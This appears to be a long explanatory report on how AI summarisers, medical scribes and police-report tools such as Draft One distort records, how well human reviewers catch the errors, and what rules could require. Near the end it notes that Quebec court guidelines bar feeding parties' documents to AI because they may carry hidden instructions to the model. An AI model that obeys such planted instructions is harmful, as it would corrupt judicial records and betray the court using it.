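For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, published in February 2025, BBC journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. The journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Among answers that cited the BBC, 19% contained factual errors such as wrong dates or numbers. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

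The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, followed this with *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37%.

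The 20% and 13% figures are the most relevant to records, because an answer with a poor source may still be accurate. But the 20% includes cases in which the assistant correctly described an old article. The journalists may have judged strictly because technology companies were using their employers' work, though they also knew the stories well. Both rounds tested assistants from mid-2025 or earlier.

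AI summaries of scientific research tend to overstate how widely a result applies. In their 2025 comparison of 4,900 summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same kind of medical articles. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, contrary to the general trend that Queen and Zou found, but the newest models tested dated from early 2025.

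Williams found similar results in 51 hand-checked outputs from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The outputs were scored on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. They scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and second lowest on the accuracy of numerical results, with 2.29. Telling the models to use only the trial record evidently had limited effect, though a second reader might have scored the summaries differently.

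### Repeated rewriting

Errors can build up when one restatement becomes the source for the next. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested what happens to a document over 20 consecutive edits, using pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger has the same contents as the original. A program compared the two versions and ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g.

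One study tested 19 models on repeated edits to documents from 52 fields. After the first pair of edits, the three best models had preserved 94% to 97% of the content. After ten pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81%, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 72%. The average for all 19 models was about half.

About 80% of the total loss came from single rounds in which a model lost 10% or more of the content, sometimes after several nearly perfect rounds. An office could therefore check the first few versions of a document, find nothing wrong and miss a later failure. By contrast, Belem and colleagues found that certainty rose steadily when models repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences.

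Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. Alterations may be harder to notice because the document keeps its length and all its sections. Models also did worse on longer documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), but only 60% of those of about 10,000. A 50-page interview transcript is probably longer than 10,000 tokens.

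The tests were harder than most office work. Each document came with files on related topics that the edits did not require, and nobody corrected anything between rounds. Reorganising a ledger 20 times is also very different from summarising an interview once. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from Microsoft, which employs all three researchers, calls the exercise a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks between steps.

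Models have been improving quickly at this task. GPT-4o, the model family behind the Home Office's summaries, preserved 15% of the content. GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, preserved 72%. Laban and colleagues did not test the models released in autumn 2026, which may do considerably better.

### How often people make the same mistakes

People also get records wrong, so none of these rates shows whether AI makes records worse. In *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Weiner and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to see 36 American doctors, then compared the doctors' notes on 105 visits with the recordings. Nine in ten notes contained at least one error. The doctors left out 455 findings and recorded 181 that never occurred, so documenting an examination that did not take place is not a new problem.

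Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 22,000 American patients who had read their doctors' notes. About one in five reported a mistake, and roughly two in five of those considered it serious. Many of the others could have missed an error, particularly an omission.

The 90% for doctors and the 31% for AI scribes don't show that scribes are three times as good, because the two figures rest on different standards. Weiner and colleagues counted every discrepancy on their checklist, which is closer to the lenient standard under which 97% of the AI notes failed. A fair comparison would have the same people judge both kinds of note by the same standard.

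Fox and colleagues describe two studies that compared notes by AI scribes with notes by people. In one, by a supplier of AI scribes, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes doctors wrote about the same consultations. In the other, 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases, without knowing which were which. They rated the human notes higher on every quality they assessed. People did better in both studies, though by a modest margin in the first. The people in the second study may have had more time and attention for their notes than a doctor finishing a clinic in the evening.

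Human authors also misdescribe sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies of whether articles in medical journals accurately represent the works they cite. About 17% of the references did not fully support the statement attached to them, and about 8% had a major error. The 17% figure is close to the rate for the better legal tools in 2024, but the two are not directly comparable because the legal tools had to find an answer as well as describe a source.

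In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared lawyers with four AI products, including ChatGPT, on about 200 legal research questions. The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the products scored between 74% and 78%. The scores covered the whole answer, including its sources and whether a lawyer could pass it on to a client. A product could therefore score higher than the lawyers overall and still misdescribe the cases it cited more often than they did.

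## Whether a human reviewer can catch the change

An error in a draft matters much less if somebody corrects it before filing, and two of the four views assume that somebody will. The first is that the signer should be accountable. This depends on the signer being able to find distortions, because otherwise a signature only determines who is blamed. The second is that summarising is clerical work, which its supporters defend by arguing that a professional reads everything the tool writes. Both views lose much of their support if reviewers miss most distortions.

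### Why a distortion is harder to find than an invented source

A distorted summary has a genuine source, so a quick search won't expose the error, just as it wouldn't expose a false description of a real court case. To discover that "two police officers" is wrong, a caseworker has to find the page where the applicant described the men, which is the reading the summary should have saved her. She would have to read the whole transcript to notice that the summary leaves out the brother's arrest.

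Many errors are also small. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined AI answers to questions about European guidelines on heart disease. Of 59 errors that experts confirmed, 42% changed a numerical threshold and 24% changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only 10% credited a source with something it did not contain. A reviewer who does not know the correct threshold cannot tell from the answer alone that the number is wrong.

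Errors are also rare enough that a reviewer can lose vigilance. Doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in GPT-4's clinical notes. At that rate, a reviewer reads about 67 sentences without a hallucination for every one that has one.

### When memory is the only check

A doctor who signs a scribe's draft often checks it against her memory of the consultation. Defenders of the clerical view consider this a strength, because she was in the room. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how a wrong summary affects the memory of someone who saw the event.

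The researchers used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The main difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield (give way) sign. The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for five factual, neutral summaries each of each clip. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and one stated that the pedestrian never entered the road. Every summary had between 7 and 21 mistakes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post that describes the method in detail. Twenty summaries of two short animations are a poor guide to error rates elsewhere, and summarising video is a different task from summarising a transcript.

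In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. One to two days later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions. The key question was which sign the car had approached. Among people whose summary matched the clip, 83.6% answered correctly. Among those whose summary named the other sign, 44.8% did, which is worse than guessing. Participants still remembered other details of the clip, since 96.6% of them knew whether it took place by day or by night.

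The researchers made the misleading summaries themselves by replacing sentences in AI-written ones. The experiment therefore measures how a plausible error affects a reader's memory, but not how often a model would make that error. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it made no difference whether participants were told a person or an AI had written the summary. Being unfamiliar with AI or distrusting it didn't help either.

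A doctor who reads the draft within minutes is better placed to catch a change than these participants were. Her memory is fresher, and she is looking for mistakes, whereas they were taking a memory test. The timing probably matters. Sim and colleagues modelled their work on experiments from 1978, in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues found that misleading information reduced accuracy more when people received it just before a memory test than straight after the event. A doctor who leaves her drafts until the next day is much closer to the situation of Sim's participants.

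The effect also weakens any later inquiry. Once a doctor has read and approved a false sentence, she may sincerely remember the consultation that way, so her confirmation is weak evidence that the note is accurate unless somebody has kept the recording. Similarly, showing an asylum applicant the summary of her interview would let her correct it but could also alter her memory of what she said, which is a reason to give her the transcript at the same time.

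Discussing a record with a chatbot may distort memory more than reading a written summary does. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots introduced false points. The MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, reports that misleading chatbots produced significantly more false memories than misleading summaries. Officials who question a chatbot about a case file could be more likely to misremember it than officials who read a one-page summary.

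### How much reviewers catch

A reviewer who opens the record does not have to rely on memory, but may still miss many errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and did roughly as well on omissions as on factual mistakes. AI judges, by contrast, are far worse at omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied AI summaries of medical documents and found that clinicians working without help noticed 50.4% of the important omissions. Only three clinicians took part, so another three might have done noticeably better or worse.

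Review has worked much better on notes made by speech recognition. *For the record*, a survey of research on voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed them. One likely reason is that a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, whereas a language model's mistakes usually make sense.

If 31% of drafts contain an error, as in Fox and colleagues' test of three commercial scribes, and reviewers correct a quarter of the faulty drafts, about 23% of filed notes will still be wrong. If reviewers correct 88%, matching the improvement in the speech recognition notes, fewer than 4% will be wrong.

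Doctors' edits give less direct evidence. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* has editing data for 960 AI-drafted notes. Doctors typically changed 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. An unedited note may have been a good draft, so these figures do not prove careless reading. But individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words. Specialty explains some of that range, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed about four times as much as family doctors. Personal style and how closely each doctor reads probably explain some of the rest.

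Court decisions such as *Leiske* contain many examples of lawyers missing errors in review, but they cannot show what share of errors lawyers catch, because judges never see the ones caught before filing.

#### Influence that reviewers do not notice

*First Impressions* (2026) suggests that automation bias can affect even people who distrust the AI, so a warning might not cure it. The study's shoppers had both AI summaries and other customers' reviews. They mostly distrusted the summaries and ranked them below the reviews. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it that way, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful.

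The result casts doubt on the Home Office's position that its summaries are only an aid, although buying a product is a much less serious decision than refusing asylum, and officials have training and duties that shoppers lack. A caseworker could honestly report that she gave the summary little weight and be mistaken. Some pilot users' doubts about the summaries may have protected them less than they thought.

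### Patients who found the error

Patients sometimes catch errors that professionals miss. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began studying AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Its researchers commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and invited the public to send in their experiences (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026).

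The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a woman who read in an AI-written record that she had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. Her test result had been "null demyelination", meaning she did not have it, but the scribe had dropped the word "null". She queried the result and the hospital corrected it. The article reports that patients are often the ones who notice such errors, but this patient was an NHS health professional, so she was unusually well placed to spot the mistake and get someone to act on it.

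Accounts like hers show that false statements can get past the review that the NHS requires. They don't show how often this happens, because people with a bad experience have more reason to write in. A poll of the general public can't measure this either, because it doesn't involve checking notes against recordings. The accounts also don't show whether a doctor read the draft and missed the error or didn't read it at all. An error can also stay in the record after someone notices it. In the case of the London man whose record wrongly listed diabetes, an employee reportedly noticed the mistake but then saved the wrong version.

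Patients can check some details better than others. A woman knows whether she has a drug allergy or told the doctor that her pain began in March. She may not know which test result the doctor was weighing, and she is unlikely to notice that a caveat has been left out if she never heard it. Her memory of the consultation can also be wrong.

### What a caseworker can reread in 23 minutes

Caseworkers in the Home Office pilot saved an average of 23 minutes per case when they had a summary. Whether they can check it properly within that time depends on the length of the transcript. Assume, for illustration, that a page holds 300 words and that a caseworker reads 240 words a minute:

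50 pages × 300 words ÷ 240 words a minute ≈ 63 minutes

23 minutes × 240 words a minute ÷ 300 words ≈ 18 pages

She can therefore reread about 18 pages of a 50-page transcript before she uses up the time the summary saved her. Rereading all 50 pages would take 40 minutes more than the summary saved.

She might not need a second reading if she reads the whole transcript once, with the summary beside her. The pilot's figures imply that caseworkers with summaries spent about 49 minutes reviewing the transcript, enough to read 39 pages at the same speed. If the typical transcript was 35 pages, they could have read all of it, and the tool may have saved them time taking notes and finding passages. If it was closer to 50 pages, they must have skimmed or skipped some of it. Without the average length, it is unclear which they did.

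Checking only the statements in the summary takes less time. If there are 20, a caseworker with 23 minutes has 69 seconds for each, which is tight when each one requires searching a long transcript. This check would still not reveal what the summary leaves out.

In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, or an hour and a half for a clinic of 20 patients. Replaying a 15-minute consultation would take 15 minutes. Its transcript would run to about 2,250 words at 150 spoken words a minute, and reading it would take more than nine minutes. A clinician who finishes in 4.5 minutes is therefore relying at least partly on memory.

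Doctors may spend more time correcting an AI-drafted reply to a patient than they would have spent writing it, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies and analysed 146,000 conversations from one health system's online portal. Doctors whose drafts need that much correction can save time only by checking them less.

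### Which checking aids help

#### Links to the source

Linking each sentence of a summary to its source passage removes most of the searching. If following a link and reading the passage takes 20 seconds, a caseworker can check 20 statements in under seven minutes and keep most of the 23 minutes saved.

Links should work best on altered statements. They can also expose an omission when the missing words are next to the linked ones. In the invented interview, a link from "She did not report it" would lead to the sentence about her brother. But a link cannot lead to a passage that the summary does not draw on at all. It also helps only if somebody follows it, and Jake Moffatt did not act on the correct page that Air Canada's chatbot had linked to. The case for links rests on this reasoning about time, which the Home Office's pilot could not test because its tool had no links. Bedi and colleagues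 tested a different aid.

#### Highlighted uncertainty

Software can mark the sentences in a summary that seem least well supported. Bedi and colleagues' system flagged between 8% and 24% of summary sentences, depending on the type of document. On 46 documents that clinicians had also examined, it flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported. These figures don't measure whether reviewers then correct more false statements, and the improvement that the researchers report from their trial with clinicians concerns omissions.

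General warnings look less promising. In Sim and colleagues' experiment, telling people that an AI wrote the summary did not protect their memories. *First Impressions* suggests that confidence scores and AI labels may also fail, because they aim to make readers more sceptical and the shoppers were already sceptical.

#### A second model as checker

The best evidence that an aid raises detection comes from Bedi and colleagues' method for finding omissions. A second model gives every sentence in the record two scores, one for how important it is and one for how likely it is that the summary left it out. The software highlights the sentences that score high enough on both. To choose the cut-offs, the researchers used past documents whose omissions a stronger model had already identified, and looked at this quantity:

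**Share missed** = important omissions not highlighted ÷ all important omissions

The cut-offs were set so that, with 95% confidence, the average share missed would be no more than 15%. This guarantee covers the average across similar documents, so it does not mean that any particular summary is safe. It also depends on which omissions the stronger model classified as important, and clinicians did not always agree with those classifications.

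Clinicians found 60.3% of omissions with the software's highlights, up from 50.4% without them, and took no longer. Together, the clinicians and the software identified 79.0%. The software therefore highlighted nearly a fifth of the omissions that the clinicians did not report. The clinicians may have overlooked these, disagreed that they mattered, or seen no need to repeat them. The result is encouraging but preliminary because it comes from 75 reviews by three people.

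The method is also less practical for long records. In consultations, the software highlighted about 15 of every 52 sentences, or 29%. In hospital records averaging 359 sentences, it highlighted 236, or 66%. If it highlighted that same 66% of a 50-page asylum transcript, the highlighted text alone would take about 41 minutes to read, which is longer than the 23 minutes saved.

Checkers raise false alarms too. In the cardiology research, an automatic checker flagged 606 possible errors. Experts confirmed 284 (47%) and attributed 235 to mistakes by the checker. Most of the rest came from differences between guidelines or between versions of the same guideline. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) says that in clinical notes, a strict checker may treat a doctor's legitimate inference as a fabrication. A reviewer who finds that about half the flags aren't real errors may start dismissing the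 correct ones.

The two checking methods that worked best for Fox and colleagues also missed omissions when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the section where the next doctor will look for it, while the diagnosis still refers to it. A human reader could easily miss that too, because the note seems complete.

#### Sample audits

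An organisation can estimate how often the tool makes errors by auditing a random sample of summaries against the full records. On the assumptions above, rereading one transcript in ten would take about six minutes per case on average, which would preserve most of the time saved. But an audit corrects only the summaries in the sample, so it does not help a caseworker catch an error in the summary she is reading.

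If auditors find no serious errors in 100 randomly chosen summaries, up to about 3% of all the summaries could still contain one. If the auditors notice only half of the faulty summaries they read, the figure could be as high as about 6%. An organisation can estimate what share of errors its auditors miss by planting known errors in some of the summaries, as Biro and colleagues did with the messages they gave to doctors.

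## How rules could change for tools that rewrite records

A tool that only summarises can fall outside most of the British, European and American rules on medical devices and high-risk AI, however often it distorts a record. Campaigners, auditors, legislators and courts have suggested or adopted parts of six changes that would narrow this gap. Some would achieve little without the others.

### Classify tools by whether they write new text

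The simplest change would be to base a tool's obligations on whether it generates new wording, regardless of the purpose its supplier states. AI scribes and interview summarisers would come under the rules, while a search index that returns a page of a transcript would stay outside them. The MHRA's guidance describes two identical scribes, one of which is a medical device only because of its advertising. Under this change, both would have the same obligations.

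In its June 2026 briefing, the Open Rights Group objected that both of the Home Office's asylum tools generate text rather than retrieve it, and so can leave out facts a caseworker needs. The Royal College of Physicians made a similar point when it called AI scribes "inference machines".

California already regulates AI-written police reports in roughly this way. SB 524, a state law in force since January 2026, covers software that drafts a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, almost regardless of the supplier's stated purpose. The definition may still be too narrow, because it appears to exclude reports that an ordinary chatbot writes from an officer's typed notes.

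A test based on new wording would be easy to apply, because anyone can compare a tool's output with its input, but it would cover too many tools. Translation programs and email assistants also generate text, and regulating all of them would cost a great deal for little benefit. Legislators could limit the rule to text that somebody files as a record about a person or uses in place of such a record. Whether the rule applied would then depend on how the deployer used the tool. The supplier of a general-purpose model may not know about that use, so its duties would have to start when it markets the model for records or a customer tells it about the use.

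The test would also miss tools that copy whole sentences, even though they can leave out an important one. Speech recognition is a borderline case. It is meant to reproduce a speaker's words, but current systems sometimes produce words nobody spoke, which is a good reason to include it.

techUK would probably object that any new category delays useful products. That depends on what the category triggers. Duties to test the tool, keep drafts and inform people are much lighter than the certification that a program for reading medical images needs.

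### Test tools on the deployer's own records

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended a minimum accuracy score for AI scribes, and the province's purchasing agency agreed. A stronger rule would require deployers to test a tool on the kind of record they hold, both before they adopt it and for as long as they use it. It would also set stricter limits for more serious errors. Fox and colleagues found that their cut-off scores did not transfer from one set of clinical notes to another, so somebody else's test is a poor substitute for the deployer's own.

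Canadian judges have accepted a weaker version. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that courts should be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved their AI systems and what safeguards apply. A court could meet that expectation even if its system had tested badly, as long as the court explained the test.

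For asylum interviews, the limits might look like these invented ones:

| Severity | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | A doubt about who followed the applicant becomes a fact | 1 summary in 100 |
| Material | The date of the incident is wrong by ten days | 1 summary in 20 |
| Minor | A street name is misspelled | None, but staff log it |

Showing that a tool meets the strictest limit takes a large sample. If 1% of summaries contained a severe error, the chance of finding none in 300 would be:

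0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

Testers who find no severe errors in 300 randomly chosen summaries can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If they notice only half of the severe errors they read, they need about 600 summaries for the same confidence. The 203 summaries that Home Office specialists checked between April and July would have been too few to reach it, even if none had contained a severe error.

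If comparing a summary with a long transcript takes an hour and a half, testing 300 summaries would take 450 hours, or about 12 weeks of one person's time. A ministry can easily spare that time but a medical practice can't, so a central buyer would have to test scribes for many practices that keep similar notes, and each practice would audit only a few of its own notes.

The testing would also have to continue, because a supplier can replace the underlying model and make the earlier results obsolete. Hopkins suggests that, between full tests, organisations track the "correction burden", a low-effort measure of how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft. A sudden rise could reveal a bad update within days. A fall is harder to interpret, because the tool may have improved or staff may have stopped reading the drafts.

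Fixed limits could also keep out tools that are better than the people they would replace. Nine in ten of the doctors' notes that Weiner and colleagues checked contained an error, so an AI scribe might fail a strict limit despite being more accurate than the doctors. Testers could have people summarise some of the same records, then mark both sets without knowing which summaries the tool wrote. This would make the test more expensive, but it would show regulators what they most need to know, which is whether records get worse when a tool takes over.

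### Keep the source, the first draft and the final text

When a false sentence turns up in a file, somebody has to work out whether the software or the reviewer put it there. Hopkins therefore wants public bodies to keep the source, the AI's unedited draft and a history of who changed what whenever a record may affect someone's rights, services, benefits, care or legal status. American police departments have already had to deal with the consequences of missing drafts.

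#### Axon's Draft One

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes police reports. It sends the audio from an officer's camera to a version of ChatGPT, which drafts a narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in. The program doesn't process the video. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that she has reviewed it and pastes the text into the department's records system.

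In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's own manuals. It found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. Axon's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the program had written. An Axon product manager had said in a public discussion that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

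Another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types. The EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of two parties. The EFF's argument is better because an officer who rewrites her own sentence can be asked what she meant, but she can't explain why a model produced a particular word.

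The officer's signature is also weaker evidence of review than it seems. Axon told a Colorado police department that, at least three times, a bug had let officers bypass the features meant to stop them from submitting unread drafts.

The best-known Draft One error was a report from Heber City, Utah, stating that an officer had turned into a frog. According to OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah*, the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. The department treated the error as a harmless oddity. *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public*, by Nott, notes that officers there reported saving six to eight hours a week with AI-written reports. Nott worries that officers in a hurry will miss other errors.

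The EFF gives a more worrying example than the frog. A suspect may say "yeah" throughout an interview to show that he is listening, and a model might record this as agreement, or even as a confession. If the program's draft is gone, a defence lawyer who finds "he agreed that he had taken the bag" in the report cannot tell whether the officer remembered it that way or left the program's sentence unchanged.

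Some prosecutors and defence lawyers have reacted to the missing drafts, which spared Axon's customers one disclosure problem but created another. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced in September 2024 that they would not accept police narratives written with AI. Nott reports that two defence lawyers in Palm Beach County, Florida, use the lack of an audit trail to attack the credibility of officers' testimony.

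#### California's SB 524

California's legislature responded with SB 524, now Penal Code section 13663. A police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the software and any recordings it worked from. The report must state that AI wrote all or part of it and name the program, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat every correction as a change in the officer's account.

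*Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, presents arguments for the law. Arreguín, who wrote the bill, argued that a police report can influence whether someone loses their freedom. The California Public Defenders Association supported the bill because police narratives too often become "the default truth". While the bill was pending, the EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply.

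An earlier version of California's law, published by the California Legislature, would have made agencies keep all the drafts created before the final report. The final law covers only the first draft, which it defines as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A committee analysis from the California Assembly describes a version that required the program to keep an audit trail, while the final law requires the agency to keep it. A department therefore has to buy software that lets it comply or find some way to save the drafts itself.

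#### Locating a change

Suppose the asylum interview had gone through a system that saved all three versions. Comparing them would locate the change.

| Source | First draft | Final text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "might be police" | "were police" | "were police" | The system made the change and the reviewer missed it. |
| "might be police" | "might be police" | "were police" | A person made the change. |
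| "might be police" | "were police" | "might be police" | The system made the change and the reviewer corrected it. |

Hopkins would log the last case as an "AI near miss". The final text is correct, so without the first draft the organisation would never learn that its tool had restated a doubt as a fact. Fifty such entries in a month would give the organisation something specific to report to the supplier.

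The comparison can still lead a department to blame the wrong party. An officer might generate a draft, dislike it and generate another. If the second draft contains an error that the first didn't, and she signs it, a department that kept only the first would conclude that she had introduced the error. The same thing happens if she pastes the draft into a second AI tool to shorten it. SB 524 doesn't prevent this because it doesn't require agencies to keep the drafts in between. Saving every version the software generates would prevent it, at least for versions made within the same system.

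The comparison cannot reveal an error made at capture, because finding one requires the audio. SB 524 requires agencies to identify the recordings behind a report, but it doesn't itself say how long they must keep those recordings.

Storage costs very little. A 50-page transcript takes about 90 kilobytes as plain text, so the text versions for 100,000 asylum cases would fit on a cheap memory stick. Departments can also afford to store audio, which needs more space. The larger costs come from finding, redacting and disclosing drafts when a lawyer asks for them. Under SB 524, the state may have to reimburse local agencies for complying, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 524*.

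The most serious difficulty is in medicine. Clinics often delete recordings of consultations because patients say things they would not want anyone to replay, and data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. Some patients might hold back if they knew the recording would be kept as long as the note. A clinic could keep the transcript and first draft permanently but delete the audio after a few months, once the patient has had a chance to read the note. Transcription errors discovered after that would be impossible to prove. The authorities normally record police interviews and asylum claims anyway, and the stakes are higher, so there is little reason to delete anything before the case and any appeals are over.

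### Tell the person and let them correct the summary

The person a record describes is often the first to notice that it is wrong, but only if they know about it. The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to tell applicants when it uses AI on their claims, publish its assessments of both tools and offer a remedy to people already affected. It has also complained that neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithmic tools. The Home Office confirmed in answer to a parliamentary question that it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook, and cited the project's pilots as the reason. The Playbook came out in February 2025, before the full release of either tool.

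A notice alone accomplishes little. A defendant who reads the sentence SB 524 requires learns that AI wrote some of the report, but not which part. A notice does make reports traceable, though. When the EFF asked for Draft One reports, the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the disclosure its officers had to include. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, who had no such requirement, said they could not produce a list.

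Letting people correct a summary would take more work. A department could send the applicant the summary and the transcript and give her, say, ten working days to reply. It would usually have to pay for a translation, and a legal adviser would need perhaps half an hour to go through both documents. Across tens of thousands of claims, this would cost a lot and add delays to a system that already has a backlog.

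Officials might also worry that applicants would use the opportunity to improve their stories. Most of this could be prevented by requiring the applicant to identify the passage in the transcript that the summary misreports, so that the official can compare the two. The department would treat anything she had not said in the interview as new evidence and date it accordingly. The hypothetical applicant could restore her brother's arrest to the summary because it is in the interview note, but a second arrest that she had never mentioned would count as new evidence.

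Courts have been reluctant to disclose their own use of AI. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines compare a judge's AI tools to law clerks and translation software. They conclude that individual judges will not typically need to disclose their use, though courts as institutions should be open about which tools they use. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, points out that the guidelines Quebec's courts published in September 2026 do not require judges to disclose it either. Lee, a lawyer in British Columbia, notes that the only reliable sign of AI in a judgment is a citation that does not check out, so lawyers have to detect it themselves.

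The comparison with a law clerk is reasonable for spelling and research but less convincing for a summary of testimony. If a summary drops a witness's "I think", checking the judgment's citations won't reveal the change. The witness could spot it, but without disclosure nobody will think to ask her.

### Base no decision on a summary alone

Almost every institution that uses AI summaries already tells its staff to consult the original. The Home Office requires caseworkers to read all the evidence. Canada's Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs, which supports federally appointed judges, advises users of one legal research tool to compare the tool's AI summaries with the full text. One Canadian court surveyed by Canadian Lawyer allowed its law clerks to use AI-generated case summaries to navigate a case but not to cite them.

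These rules are weak because it is hard to tell whether people follow them. American evidence law instead gives the job of checking to someone with a reason to do it.

#### Federal Rules of Evidence 1006 and 707

Under Rule 1006, a party may use a summary to prove the contents of documents or recordings that are too voluminous for a court to examine conveniently. The party must make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order it to bring them to court. In a fraud trial, for example, prosecutors might summarise 10,000 bank transfers in a two-page chart. The defendant's lawyers can check the chart against the transfers and show the jury any errors.

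The rule allows a decision based on a summary alone. An amendment in December 2024 clarified that a court may admit the summary whether or not anyone has introduced the originals as evidence, so the jury may never see them. The protection comes from the opponent, who has seen both the summary and its source and will benefit from finding a mistake. Asylum applicants have only half of this protection, because they can obtain the transcript but not the summary.

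Rule 1006 long predates language models and assumes that a witness can explain how somebody prepared the summary. The proposed Rule 707 would cover machine-generated evidence. If a party offered such evidence without an expert witness, on a subject that normally requires one, the judge could admit it only if it met the reliability standards for expert testimony. Those include sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

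The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not in force. Even if all the remaining bodies approved it, it could not take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court must send new rules to Congress by May of the year they take effect.

Rule 707 might not cover ordinary summaries. Condensing an interview does not normally require an expert, so a court could decide that the rule covers an AI analysis of whether the witness was lying but not a plain AI summary. Summaries would then fall outside both the rule and device regulation because people regard summarising as clerical work.

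#### What Canadian courts allow

Quebec's four levels of court, from municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, have tried to define an acceptable AI summary. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) explains that a judge may use AI for a strictly descriptive summary, without interpretation or conclusions. The summary may restate who said what and in what order, which the judge can check against the source. Only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) adds that judges must independently verify AI-generated material, and quotes the rule that "no error can be attributed to the tool used".

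Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law more accessible, told Canadian Lawyer that the line is unworkable. He thinks a summary that makes no judgment about what matters wastes AI's ability to point out inconsistencies. He also doubts that judges would have much left to summarise. The guidelines bar them from giving an AI tool their notes on a current case. They also bar documents from the parties unless someone has appropriately verified the content, because these could contain hidden instructions to the model. Shniger expects the guidelines to keep judges from entering confidential information as well, though they do not explicitly prohibit it.

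Shniger's conclusion seems right, though a more basic reason for it is that summarizing always means leaving things out, and so deciding what is relevant. But the requirement that a judge be able to verify each statement is useful, because it would catch errors about who did what and in what order.

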